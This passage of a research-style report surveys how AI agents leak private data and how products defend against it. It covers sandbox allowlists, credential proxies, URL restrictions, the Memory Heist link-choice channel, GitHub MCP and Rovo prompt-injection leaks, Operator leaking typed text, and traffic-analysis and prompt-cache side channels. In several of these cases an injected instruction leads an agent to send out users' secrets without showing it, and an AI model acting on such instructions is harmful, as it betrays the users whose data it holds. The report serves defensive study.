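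Asking the user for permission is flexible, but people get used to saying yes. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This shows that users rarely break the habit of approving, but it doesn't measure carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably harmless.

The allowlist also covers only Claude Code's shell commands. The web-fetching tool and any local tool servers run outside the sandbox under other rules. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. Users can change that setting, and Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine if they want one boundary around everything.

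### Rules for accounts and paths

Approving a host name is too coarse a rule for a service that millions of people share. A proxy that decrypts requests can apply narrower rules. Vercel's firewall, for example, can match a request's path, method and headers, so a customer could let an agent submit results to one address without letting it read anything else from the same service. Sometimes the host name is specific enough that decryption isn't needed. Amazon S3 can give each customer's storage area its own host name, and Vercel lets customers approve a single one.

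Rules of this kind address leaks like Cowork's, where data went to an approved host but the wrong account. In Lasso's GitHub case, the script brought its own access key, so a rule that accepted only the user's account would have blocked it. But a different script could have used the user's key to publish data publicly, and only a rule that also specified the repository would prevent that.

Someone has to write these rules for each service and revise them when the service changes. Decryption can also break programs. According to Anthropic, some common command-line tools on macOS may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the setting that fixes this for users of a decrypting proxy weakens network isolation.

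The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, because whoever runs the proxy can read passwords, messages and documents that TLS would otherwise hide. Vercel reduces this exposure by decrypting traffic only for domains where a customer has set up a rule that needs it. Tuttle also suggests that customers can forward requests to their own proxy, which might remove sensitive fields or keep records for compliance.

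### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a key to use an online service. If the key is in the sandbox, any code there can copy it, and a thief can keep using it after the sandbox has closed. Cloudflare, Vercel and Anthropic offer a way to keep the key out of the sandbox. The code sends its request without the key, or with a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key on the way to the approved service.

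If OpenClaw's keys had been handled this way, Lasso's script would have stolen a file of useless placeholders. The method doesn't protect documents, because the agent has to read them to do its work. It also doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who supplies their own key, as in the Cowork case. But Vercel's firewall can replace the key in a request as well as add one, and a rule that always replaced the key should send the stolen file to the user's account instead of the attacker's.

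While the sandbox is running, an injected instruction can still make the agent use a key that it can't copy, for instance to request customer records from a company database. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, and the remedy is to give each key only the permissions the task needs.

To insert keys, the proxy must decrypt traffic to the services that use them, with the same loss of privacy. Claude Code users also have to list each credential they want to hide. Unless they name the hosts that may receive it, the proxy will insert the real key in requests to any approved host. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry signatures calculated with the key. Claude Code's proxy can recalculate most of these signatures, but not those on streaming uploads, so those uploads fail.

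### Short lists for each task

Approving fewer destinations helps against all of these leaks. A host that isn't on the list can't store data for an attacker or pass it on, and an approved program has fewer places to send data. PromptArmor advises companies to create a separate Codex environment for each use, with its own vetted list.

The list can also change during a task. Vercel describes a sandbox whose network is fully open while it installs software, closed before it runs untrusted code, reopened to deliver the results once the user approves, and then closed again. Claude Code has even shorter-lived lists that each apply to a single command.

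Software packages can run code as soon as they are installed, as Lasso's did, so closing the network afterwards protects only data that wasn't in the sandbox during installation. Operators should therefore add private files after installing packages. Codex's set-up stage has both internet access and the user's secrets, so its safety depends on the packages being trustworthy.

With a short list of approved destinations, a missing host can stop a task halfway, and users who often run into this may switch to a broad preset. An agent that has to research an unfamiliar subject across the web can't work from a short list at all. A short list doesn't guarantee safety either, since Cowork leaked data through the one destination it couldn't work without.

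### Checking a request against what came before

A proxy that checks each request separately has no record that the agent opened a file of passwords a minute earlier. It can also miss a secret that leaves in pieces, as in the Silent Egress experiment. Reviewing the logs later may not help much either, since Anthropic notes that a successful attack appears in the log as an authorised request.

In the TechTalks interview, Pearl proposes software at the boundary that would track which sensitive files the agent had read in the session and block any request that would send data from them to an unrecognised server. If that check was inconclusive, a small model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request and decide whether sending it made sense.

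As TechTalks describes it, the first check would not have stopped either of Lasso's demonstrations, because GitHub and Discord were both approved. The decision would have fallen to the model, which can make mistakes and has to read data the attacker may have shaped. TechTalks gives no test results for the proposal, but the idea is sound in principle, because a password file and an outgoing message together are far more informative than the message alone.

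Pearl argues that the delay is acceptable because a user can restore a damaged file but can't recall data that has left the sandbox. Most of an agent's actions stay inside the sandbox and would not need the check. Some legitimate requests would fail, since an agent that installs a program on a company's server may have good reason to send it a key.

The system would also have to record what the agent read and inspect what it sent, which would collect a user's most sensitive material in one more place. Many companies don't have such records. Cowork's virtual machine hides its contents from the security software that companies run on employees' computers. Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which is too late to block a request.

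## Can individual tool calls be restricted so that they carry no private data?

A network proxy checks a request after the agent has made it, but the software that runs the agent can refuse a tool call before it runs if the call might contain private data. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit which web addresses their models may open, which blocks the simplest leaks even when an injection has succeeded. Some data can still leak, because an agent that can choose between permitted calls reveals information through its choice. Tools that send text, such as one that posts a comment, are even harder to restrict.

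### Addresses the model did not write

Alice's account number leaked in a web address that the model had written. In September 2025, Anthropic gave developers a web fetch tool that blocks such addresses. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation through the user's messages, the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. The tool blocks any address that Claude generates. It also blocks addresses from code running in Anthropic's containers, presumably because a program could attach a secret to an address as easily as the model could.

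With this tool, Alice's agent could still open the exact address in the attacker's email. But adding her account number would create an address that had never appeared in the conversation, and the software would refuse it. Willison tested Claude's consumer app and found the same limit.

Willison also saw a weakness in treating the user's messages as a safe source. Many applications paste an email or document into the message the model receives as the user's, so a stranger's address can count as one the user supplied. The stranger writes the address without knowing Alice's account number, so the address can't contain it. But the stranger can supply several addresses, and the model then has to choose between them.

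### The choice of link is information

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that this kind of choice was enough to leak personal data from Claude's chat app. The app adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new one, and Claude can also search the full history. Paul first asked Claude to open an address containing his name, and the tool blocked the request, as Anthropic intended. He then found that Claude could follow any link on a page it had already fetched, and the page's owner decides which links it contains.

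Paul built a website that got Claude to choose links based on the information it had about him. His server recorded the choices, which revealed his full name, employer and home town, although the conversation on the screen looked harmless.

Claude never composed an address, so Anthropic's rule worked exactly as written. The rule assumed that an address the attacker wrote could not tell the attacker anything new. But if a page offers *n* links and the model's choice depends on a secret, the page's owner learns up to

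log₂ *n* bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One choice among 26 links reveals up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A series of *k* choices reveals up to *k* × log₂ *n*. Eight choices among 26 links can distinguish about 209 billion possibilities, which is more than enough for any ten-digit phone number.

The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, but this makes no difference here because the information is in the choice of link, not the length of the address. Developers can also cap the number of fetches per request, though the documentation lists no default cap. With a cap of five, the first fetch opens the attacker's page and the other four can each reveal a choice. That allows about 19 bits if each page has 26 links and about 40 bits if each has 1,000, which is again enough for the phone number. A cap therefore has to be very low to give much protection.

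Johann Rehberger had described a version of this weakness in 2023. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes another in ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it received, but an attacker could supply a set of complete addresses for it to choose from. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. In July 2026, Claude's tool still relied on much the same assumption.

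Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. Paul received no bounty because Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* describes the same fix.

The change makes browsing less useful, since people normally explore a website by following links, and Claude now needs the user or a search to supply each page's address. Claude's choice of which search result to open could still reveal a little private data, but the attacker would first have to get several of their own pages to appear in the results.

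### OpenAI's check against a public index

Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, OpenAI's software checks whether the address was public independently of the user's conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler, a program that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The software looks for the exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is missing, the software tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before opening it.

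An address containing Alice's account number would almost certainly be missing from the index, because the crawler had no access to the number. OpenAI chose the index over a list of trusted sites because those sites could redirect visitors elsewhere and the list would trigger too many warnings. The index lets an agent visit far more of the web than a short list would, and allows a closer check of each address.

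OpenAI aims to guarantee only that an agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address it requests. It does not promise that the page at that address is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions.

The agent can still leak data by choosing among indexed addresses. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the check, according to Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red. An attacker who owns a large website probably already has enough indexed pages to do this. But the attacker has to prepare those pages in advance, whereas Paul's website could create new links while Claude was browsing.

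Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If the agent can open each of *n* addresses only once, and the attacker learns only which pages it visited, the attacker gets at most *n* bits, one for each page. A server can usually also record the order of the visits, which raises the limit. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already uses either measure.

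He considers the check a significant improvement, but worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about it or use it. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

### Lockdown Mode and the live request

If the agent reads a stored copy of a page, the page's owner can't record the visit. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). This prevents the agent from leaking data through the links it chooses to open or the addresses it composes. OpenAI introduced the mode for enterprise customers in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

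Restricting tool calls makes the product less capable. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be out of date or missing. The mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research, and it stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. ChatGPT may also not show images in ordinary answers. OpenAI designed the mode for people who handle sensitive data and thinks most users don't need it.

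Connected apps are the main remaining risk. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, and to let trusted apps write only after confirming that an attacker won't see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can bring in private data that leaks by another route.

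On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, and users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents all leaks, and names "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" as one remaining risk.

### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

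Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak that depended on such a combination. GitHub stores code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in most public ones. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to an account with both kinds of repository.

The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository, one of which contained an injection. The agent followed the injected instructions, read the private repositories and wrote about them in a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

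Every tool worked as its makers intended, and Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the connector. A rule about where web addresses come from would not have helped either, because the private data was in the text of the proposed change, which an agent has to write itself.

Invariant recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and published a rule that allows only one repository per session. Software compares the repository in each tool call with the one in earlier calls, and refuses the call if they differ. The rule would have stopped the leak when the agent first tried to read a private repository, without the software having to recognise private data.

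Invariant makes software that enforces such rules. Its claim that the agent keeps "full functionality" within them is true only of tasks that fit in one repository. A programmer who wants to update two related projects together would have to turn the rule off. A narrower rule could let the agent work on both but stop it from writing to a public repository after reading a private one. Neither rule would stop the agent from sending the data out with a different tool, such as one that opens web pages.

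### A setting that missed one tool

Administrators can also restrict an agent by removing tools, but they need to know which tools a setting removes. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 case in which a setting left a dangerous tool active. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian products such as Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds company documents.

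In the demonstration, a user uploaded a file containing a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo put text from tickets and documents into a web address and opened it without asking for approval. When the user returned to the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets. Rovo had no protection against opening an address that the model had composed. Anthropic's web fetch rule was designed to prevent this simple kind of leak.

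The leak worked even when an organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting did not remove the tool for opening search results, which could also open other addresses. An administrator who turns off web search could reasonably expect the agent to stop contacting outside websites. To find out that it had not, the administrator would need a full list of the agent's tools or a test that recorded its network requests.

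PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report but did not reply to several follow-ups, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later.

### What a user can judge from an approval prompt

When software can't determine whether a call is safe, a product can show the user a confirmation prompt. This works best when the prompt includes everything the user has to judge. For example, Alice can check the recipient and read the message before an agent sends an email.

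A web address is harder to judge. OpenAI's warning shows the address and explains that it may contain information from the conversation. Alice might notice her account number there, but she probably wouldn't recognise it if it were disguised. If the choice of link itself leaks the data, the address looks ordinary because it contains nothing secret.

Most confirmation prompts also cover a single action, while a leak may need several. Claude Desktop, the program in the GitHub case, asks users to confirm individual tool calls by default. Reading the public issues would have looked reasonable, because the user had asked for it. The best chance to stop the leak came at the end, when the user could have read the proposed change and remembered that the repository was public. Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions.

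### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier data. Neither figure separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

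Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous. According to a summary on the website Hyrax, participants blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

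Fatigue could explain the decline but not the whole problem, because even early in a session the testers let through more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands. Either they were not checking carefully from the start or they could not tell from the prompt that a command was dangerous. Fewer prompts would help only with the first problem.

The test covered commands in a coding tool, so people might do better when reviewing an email they can read in full. Anthropic was also making a case for its own classifier. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to support using automatic review for routine commands, although the classifier missed 116 of the commands.

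Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. But users may reject plans because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with security. Approving a whole plan means fewer interruptions, but an agent often reads the attacker's text after the user approves the plan. The approval therefore protects the user only if software restricts the agent to what the plan allowed.

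### Text that left before anyone pressed submit

A careful user can't stop a leak if the product asks for confirmation too late. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes such a case from February 2025 in Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser for the user. Operator could involve the user in three ways: asking them to watch what it was doing, asking a question in the chat, or pausing to show a separate confirmation window.

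Rehberger tested Operator and found that it often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. He built a page that sent text to his server as soon as it was typed. An injection in a GitHub issue then led Operator to copy a private email address from a website where the user was logged in and type it into his page. The address reached his server without anyone pressing a button. In another demonstration, Operator leaked a user's home address and phone number from a travel site.

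In its confirmations, OpenAI treated form submission as the point at which data leaves, but many ordinary websites save or process text while the user is still typing. It would be safer to check before the agent types private data into a page, or before it opens an unfamiliar page while holding such data. Either check would give users more prompts and so increase their fatigue.

The prompts that did appear were often too vague to help. Most warned only that a website might contain instructions that conflicted with the user's, without identifying the instructions or the website. They also appeared inconsistently. In one early test, Operator changed the user's GitHub status without a confirmation prompt, but Rehberger could not reproduce this later.

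Rehberger told OpenAI about the leaks roughly three weeks before he published. His demonstrations worked quite reliably until about a week before publication, then stopped. He did not know what OpenAI had changed.

### What software enforces and what people decide

In all of these defences, software makes part of the decision and leaves the rest to the model or a person.

| Restriction | What software enforces | What depends on judgement |
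|---|---|---|
| Rule against composed addresses | The model can't open an address it wrote | The model chooses among the permitted addresses |
| Check against a public index | An unknown address doesn't open automatically | The user decides about unknown addresses, and the model chooses among known ones |
| Lockdown Mode | The model browses only stored copies of pages | Administrators choose the apps, and personal users can turn the mode off |
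| One repository per session | The agent can't use a second repository | The model decides what to write in the first |
| Approval prompt | The action waits for an answer | The user decides whether it is safe |
| Automatic review of commands | A blocked command doesn't run | A classifier decides which commands to block |

The first four restrictions still work when an injection succeeds, provided the software applies them to every relevant tool. They limit where a request can go or which calls can follow one another, without having to recognise private data. The last two rely on a person or system recognising danger, so an attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine.

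A tool that lets the model write free text to an outsider can always carry private data. A developer can make such a tool safer by replacing the free text with a short list of fixed messages. For example, an agent that tests software might be allowed to send only "passed" or "failed" to a fixed recipient. The wording of each report could then reveal at most one bit, though the agent could still reveal more through the report's timing.

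## What can an outsider learn from the timing and size of traffic alone?

Someone watching an agent's encrypted traffic can sometimes work out the topic of a conversation or the question behind a research task, even when the agent sends nothing to an attacker. Encryption hides a message's content but not its size, timing or destination server. These leaks are side channels in the strict sense and need no injected instruction.

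### Why a streamed answer has a recognisable pattern

Most chat services stream their answers, so the network carries a long series of small encrypted messages, each with one or a few tokens. TLS normally preserves their length apart from a fixed addition:

size of encrypted message = size of original text + constant.

A longer word therefore makes a longer message. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the sequence of lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbots' answers.

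The gaps between messages also carry information. Some services generate predictable words faster than surprising ones, and *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes research that used the resulting delays to learn about encrypted conversations.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, examines whether the timing and size of encrypted traffic reveal what a user is asking about. It assumes an observer who can record the traffic but not decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi.

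The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version to a model 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes of messages and the time between them, and tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question left out of training.

They repeated this for 28 models and scored the results by combining precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the best score for nine of the models. The last column is a projection for more realistic surveillance, with one target conversation for every 10,000 others and a classifier set to catch a fifth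 of the targets.

| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Score | Projected precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 1.0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 1.0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft Azure) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
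| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% |

The paper's text reports 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but its results show only 13 at 98% or higher. Either way, the weakness was common across the industry, and message sizes alone were usually enough to exploit it.

The projected precision was 100% for 17 models, but a single false alarm would have lowered it sharply. The paper's numbers are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated questions, and 100% precision means that the classifier raised no false alarms on them. One false alarm in 2,300 is about four in 10,000. Because the classifier would catch only a fifth of the targets, that rate would reduce precision to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

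The background questions also had nothing to do with the target topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether an observer could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud. But accuracy rose with more training data, and the researchers tested only single questions. A long conversation would give an observer more traffic to analyze.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone has used the attack in the wild. That is only mildly reassuring, because an observer who just records traffic leaves nothing for a victim to find.

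### Padding, batching and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before the fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

OpenAI responded by padding each piece of the answer with a random amount of meaningless text, so that its size no longer matches the words. Azure copied this, and Mistral added something similar. Padding uses a little extra data but doesn't slow the answer down. In a new test on Azure's GPT-4o mini, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The time between messages was still visible, which probably explains part of the classifier's remaining success.

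Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), nevertheless concludes that Azure's padding leaves no practical risk. That could be true despite the small drop in the score. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of only 1.5%, so nearly all of an observer's alarms would have been false.

The researchers also simulated batching, which sends several tokens in one message. Groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, though the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Some providers already grouped tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages, and Alibaba's model still scored 99.1% with about four tokens per message. Larger groups hide more but make the text reach the user in bursts.

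The third option is to insert fake messages at random times. This doesn't slow the answer, but it doubles or triples the traffic. It lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by about five points.

*NetEcho* (2025), by contrast, found existing countermeasures ineffective. It tested seven common ways of deploying language models and reports recovering users' prompts and the models' answers with an average success rate of 95%. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWatermark*, point out that the method relies on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law. That limits how widely it applies, but those are also fields where people most need confidentiality. Microsoft's conclusion is therefore best read as covering only the attack Microsoft tested.

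### Agents leave a longer trail

An agent usually makes many model calls for one task, so an observer has a longer pattern to analyse. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents carry out ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without any information about data sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing.

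The test was easier than real surveillance. The classifier only had to choose among ten known kinds of task, and every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server. When the researchers trained it on agents organised one way and tested it on agents organised differently, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows how an observer can tell from traffic which agents a person uses, then infer personal attributes from that person's pattern of use over time.

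### The sites a research agent visits

Where traffic goes can reveal more than its size. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on a user's own computer and search the web to answer a question, in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. These agents typically visit 70 to 140 domains per question. People may choose a local agent for privacy, but their internet provider can usually see which domains it visits, though not the full addresses or the pages.

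The researchers gave GPT-4o five examples of questions paired with the domains an agent had visited, then asked it to reconstruct 20 new questions from the domains alone. A second model scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The reconstructions averaged 0.77 for capturing the user's goal and about 0.74 for the type of source, but only 0.52 for the precise subject. An observer might learn that someone is comparing work visas in southern Europe without learning which countries. Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the reconstructions.

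To test whether an observer could infer personal traits, the researchers invented users with 32 recorded traits each and simulated a week of searches. The observer inferred 12 to 14 traits with high accuracy for most of these users, and 19 for some. Health insurance status scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90. These results probably overstate the risk to real people, because the researchers wrote some of the traits into the searches. The high score on veteran status is also less impressive because most people aren't veterans, so an observer could usually guess right without seeing any traffic.

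One defence is to run decoy searches alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered the outsider's score for inferring the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to about 0.57. Oddly, decoys worked less well when the researchers shuffled all the visits together. Each decoy also uses the time and bandwidth of a full research task.

Visiting fewer sites also reduces the leak and takes fewer resources. When the agent used only a tenth of the domains, the goal score also fell to 0.61, while the rated quality of its reports barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54. Quality dropped noticeably only when the agent used 2% of the domains. An agent can also get more information from broad sites such as Wikipedia, where a visit reveals little about the question. Jeong and colleagues regard VPNs and anonymity networks as the only robust protection, although a VPN provider can observe the traffic.

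### What a fast reply reveals about other customers

Prompt caching can leak information to a different kind of outsider, another customer of the same service. To save computing time, a provider may store its intermediate calculations for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the later reply starts sooner. If unrelated customers share a cache, one can guess how a prompt begins, send that text, and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

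Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent 5,000 tokens of random letters, and a second sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of them. They compared the reply times with those for entirely new text, using 250 measurements of each and a very strict statistical threshold. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for a model used for searching text, while its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

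An attacker can use this channel to confirm guesses, but not easily to recover unknown text. Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to recover prompts one token at a time. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional matching token, and one wrong token invalidates every later guess. Each guess also enters the cache, so a repeated measurement may detect only the attacker's own earlier attempt. Standard forms with a few blanks for personal details could be easier targets.

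The researchers recommend a separate cache for each user. A provider could instead delay the fast replies to match the slow ones. This still saves computing time but gives customers no benefit. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the savings, because different users seldom send long identical openings. *Mirage* (2026) treats the loss of sharing between users as a real drawback and describes systems that separate only the sensitive entries.

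A company between the customer and the provider can undo the fix. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept different accounts' caches separate. But when two customers used them through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one account, they shared a cache again. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as one customer. On Groq, every test across accounts produced a match, which Groq reported in a field of its reply. On OpenAI, 4.8% of tests did.

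Customers who supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter got separate caches again. Fahey reports that OpenRouter acknowledged the findings and asked to see the code, but did not respond after he gave it access. He does not report a fix.

### Has an injected instruction shaped these signals?

Li and colleagues demonstrated a covert channel in Claude Code, a deployed product, though only in their own tests. Text planted in a skill file could alter Claude Code's encrypted traffic so that an outsider could tell whether a user's request touched on subjects the attacker had chosen.

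The evidence is still preliminary. The researchers showed that they could recognise traffic from altered skills, but they did not fully measure how accurately an observer could recover private information, and they leave that to later work. No published report describes anyone using the technique against real users. Li and colleagues recommend that tools that scan skills for malicious behaviour also scan for instructions that produce patterned traffic, which they do not currently do.

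### How these leaks compare with direct requests

| Leak | Who can observe it | What it can reveal | What a defence costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to an attacker's server | The server's owner, from anywhere | The exact data | Blocked sites, tools or features |
| Size and timing of a streamed answer | Anyone on the network path | The likely topic | Extra traffic, or text that arrives in bursts |
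| Sites an agent visits | Anyone on the network path | The rough question and some traits | Decoy searches, fewer sources or a VPN |
| Shared prompt cache | Another customer of the service | Whether a guessed opening was used recently | Some lost savings |

For most people, direct requests are the more serious danger because they can carry the secret itself, as in Lan and colleagues' experiment. The stranger who emails Alice can't normally watch her network, and even an outsider with that access would be unlikely to learn her account number from the size of her messages.

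The risk is different for someone whose adversary is their government or internet provider, which can watch many people's traffic at once without sending them anything. Learning that a person asked about a banned subject may be enough to cause harm. An allowlist doesn't help, because the observer can still see the size and timing of traffic to approved servers.

Providers control most of the remedies, but Microsoft suggests that users choose a provider that pads its answers, turn off streaming where possible, and avoid highly sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

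## Can an agent be designed so that leaks are ruled out by proof?

Researchers have proved that some agents can't leak secrets through their messages and tool calls, even when a model obeys an injected instruction. They get this guarantee by limiting what the agent can do with untrusted text, which often prevents it from finishing legitimate tasks. The proofs don't cover the size and timing of encrypted traffic, and they hold only if the software around the model works as the researchers assumed.

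### Comparing two runs

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formalised in 1982, compares pairs of runs. Suppose two runs of an agent receive the same public input *x*, which includes anything the attacker sends, but hold different secrets, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Let *O*(*x*, *s*) be everything the observer sees during a run. The agent satisfies noninterference if

*O*(*x*, *s*₁) = *O*(*x*, *s*₂)

for every input and every pair of secrets. The observer then learns nothing about the secret, because any other secret would have looked the same.

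Alice's agent fails this test. If her account number ends in 1 in one run and 2 in the other, the same malicious email makes the agent request two different addresses. One such pair of runs is enough to show that an agent leaks, but showing that it doesn't takes a proof, because no set of tests can cover every pair of runs for every possible email.

Noninterference also rules out useful agents. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability. Different calendars produce different answers, so the assistant violates noninterference while doing what its user wants.

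Declassification, the permitted release of data, relaxes the requirement. A release policy *d* picks out the part of the secret that the agent may reveal, and the two views have to match only when

*d*(*s*₁) = *d*(*s*₂).

If *d* gives Alice's free hours, the assistant may reveal them, but an observer must not be able to distinguish two calendars with the same free hours and different meeting titles. Someone has to write a policy like this for each task. Dongol also objects that a release policy describes what an agent may disclose, not what an injection adds.

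The same idea can protect an agent's actions from an attacker. Here the two runs differ in their untrusted text, and the values that the agent treats as trusted must stay the same, so an attacker's email couldn't change which account receives a payment. Useful agents need exceptions too, for instance to pay a bill that arrives by email. Researchers use the term "endorsement" for deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted.

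### A planner that never reads the email

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads an email also chooses the next tool call. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides this work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, but has no tools and can only return an answer.

For Alice's request, the privileged model might write a plan to read the latest email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show Alice the summary. The plan refers to the email and the summary by name, so the privileged model never sees the contents of either. If the email contains an instruction to fetch a web page, only the quarantined model reads it. That model has no fetch tool, so the worst it can do is write a misleading summary.

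A corrupted answer can still leak data if the plan sends it to someone. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the attacker doesn't have to add a tool call because the plan already includes the one that sends the reply.

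### Labels and the check before each call

Information-flow control can catch this leak. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives. The notes might be labeled "secret" and the email "untrusted". Anything computed from both gets both labels. Before the send tool runs, the software checks the message's labels and refuses to send secret data to an outsider. Rewording the notes doesn't help the attacker, because the labels depend on where the data came from.

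The software also has to check whether the decision to make the call depended on secret data. If the agent sends a message containing only "yes" when Alice's balance is high, and never otherwise, the message reveals that her balance is high. A careful system therefore treats everything a program does inside a branch that depends on secret data as secret too.

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems published in 2025, combine labels with the dual-model pattern. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program. An interpreter runs it, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a separate policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that per-tool policies allow detailed rules, but the guarantee depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

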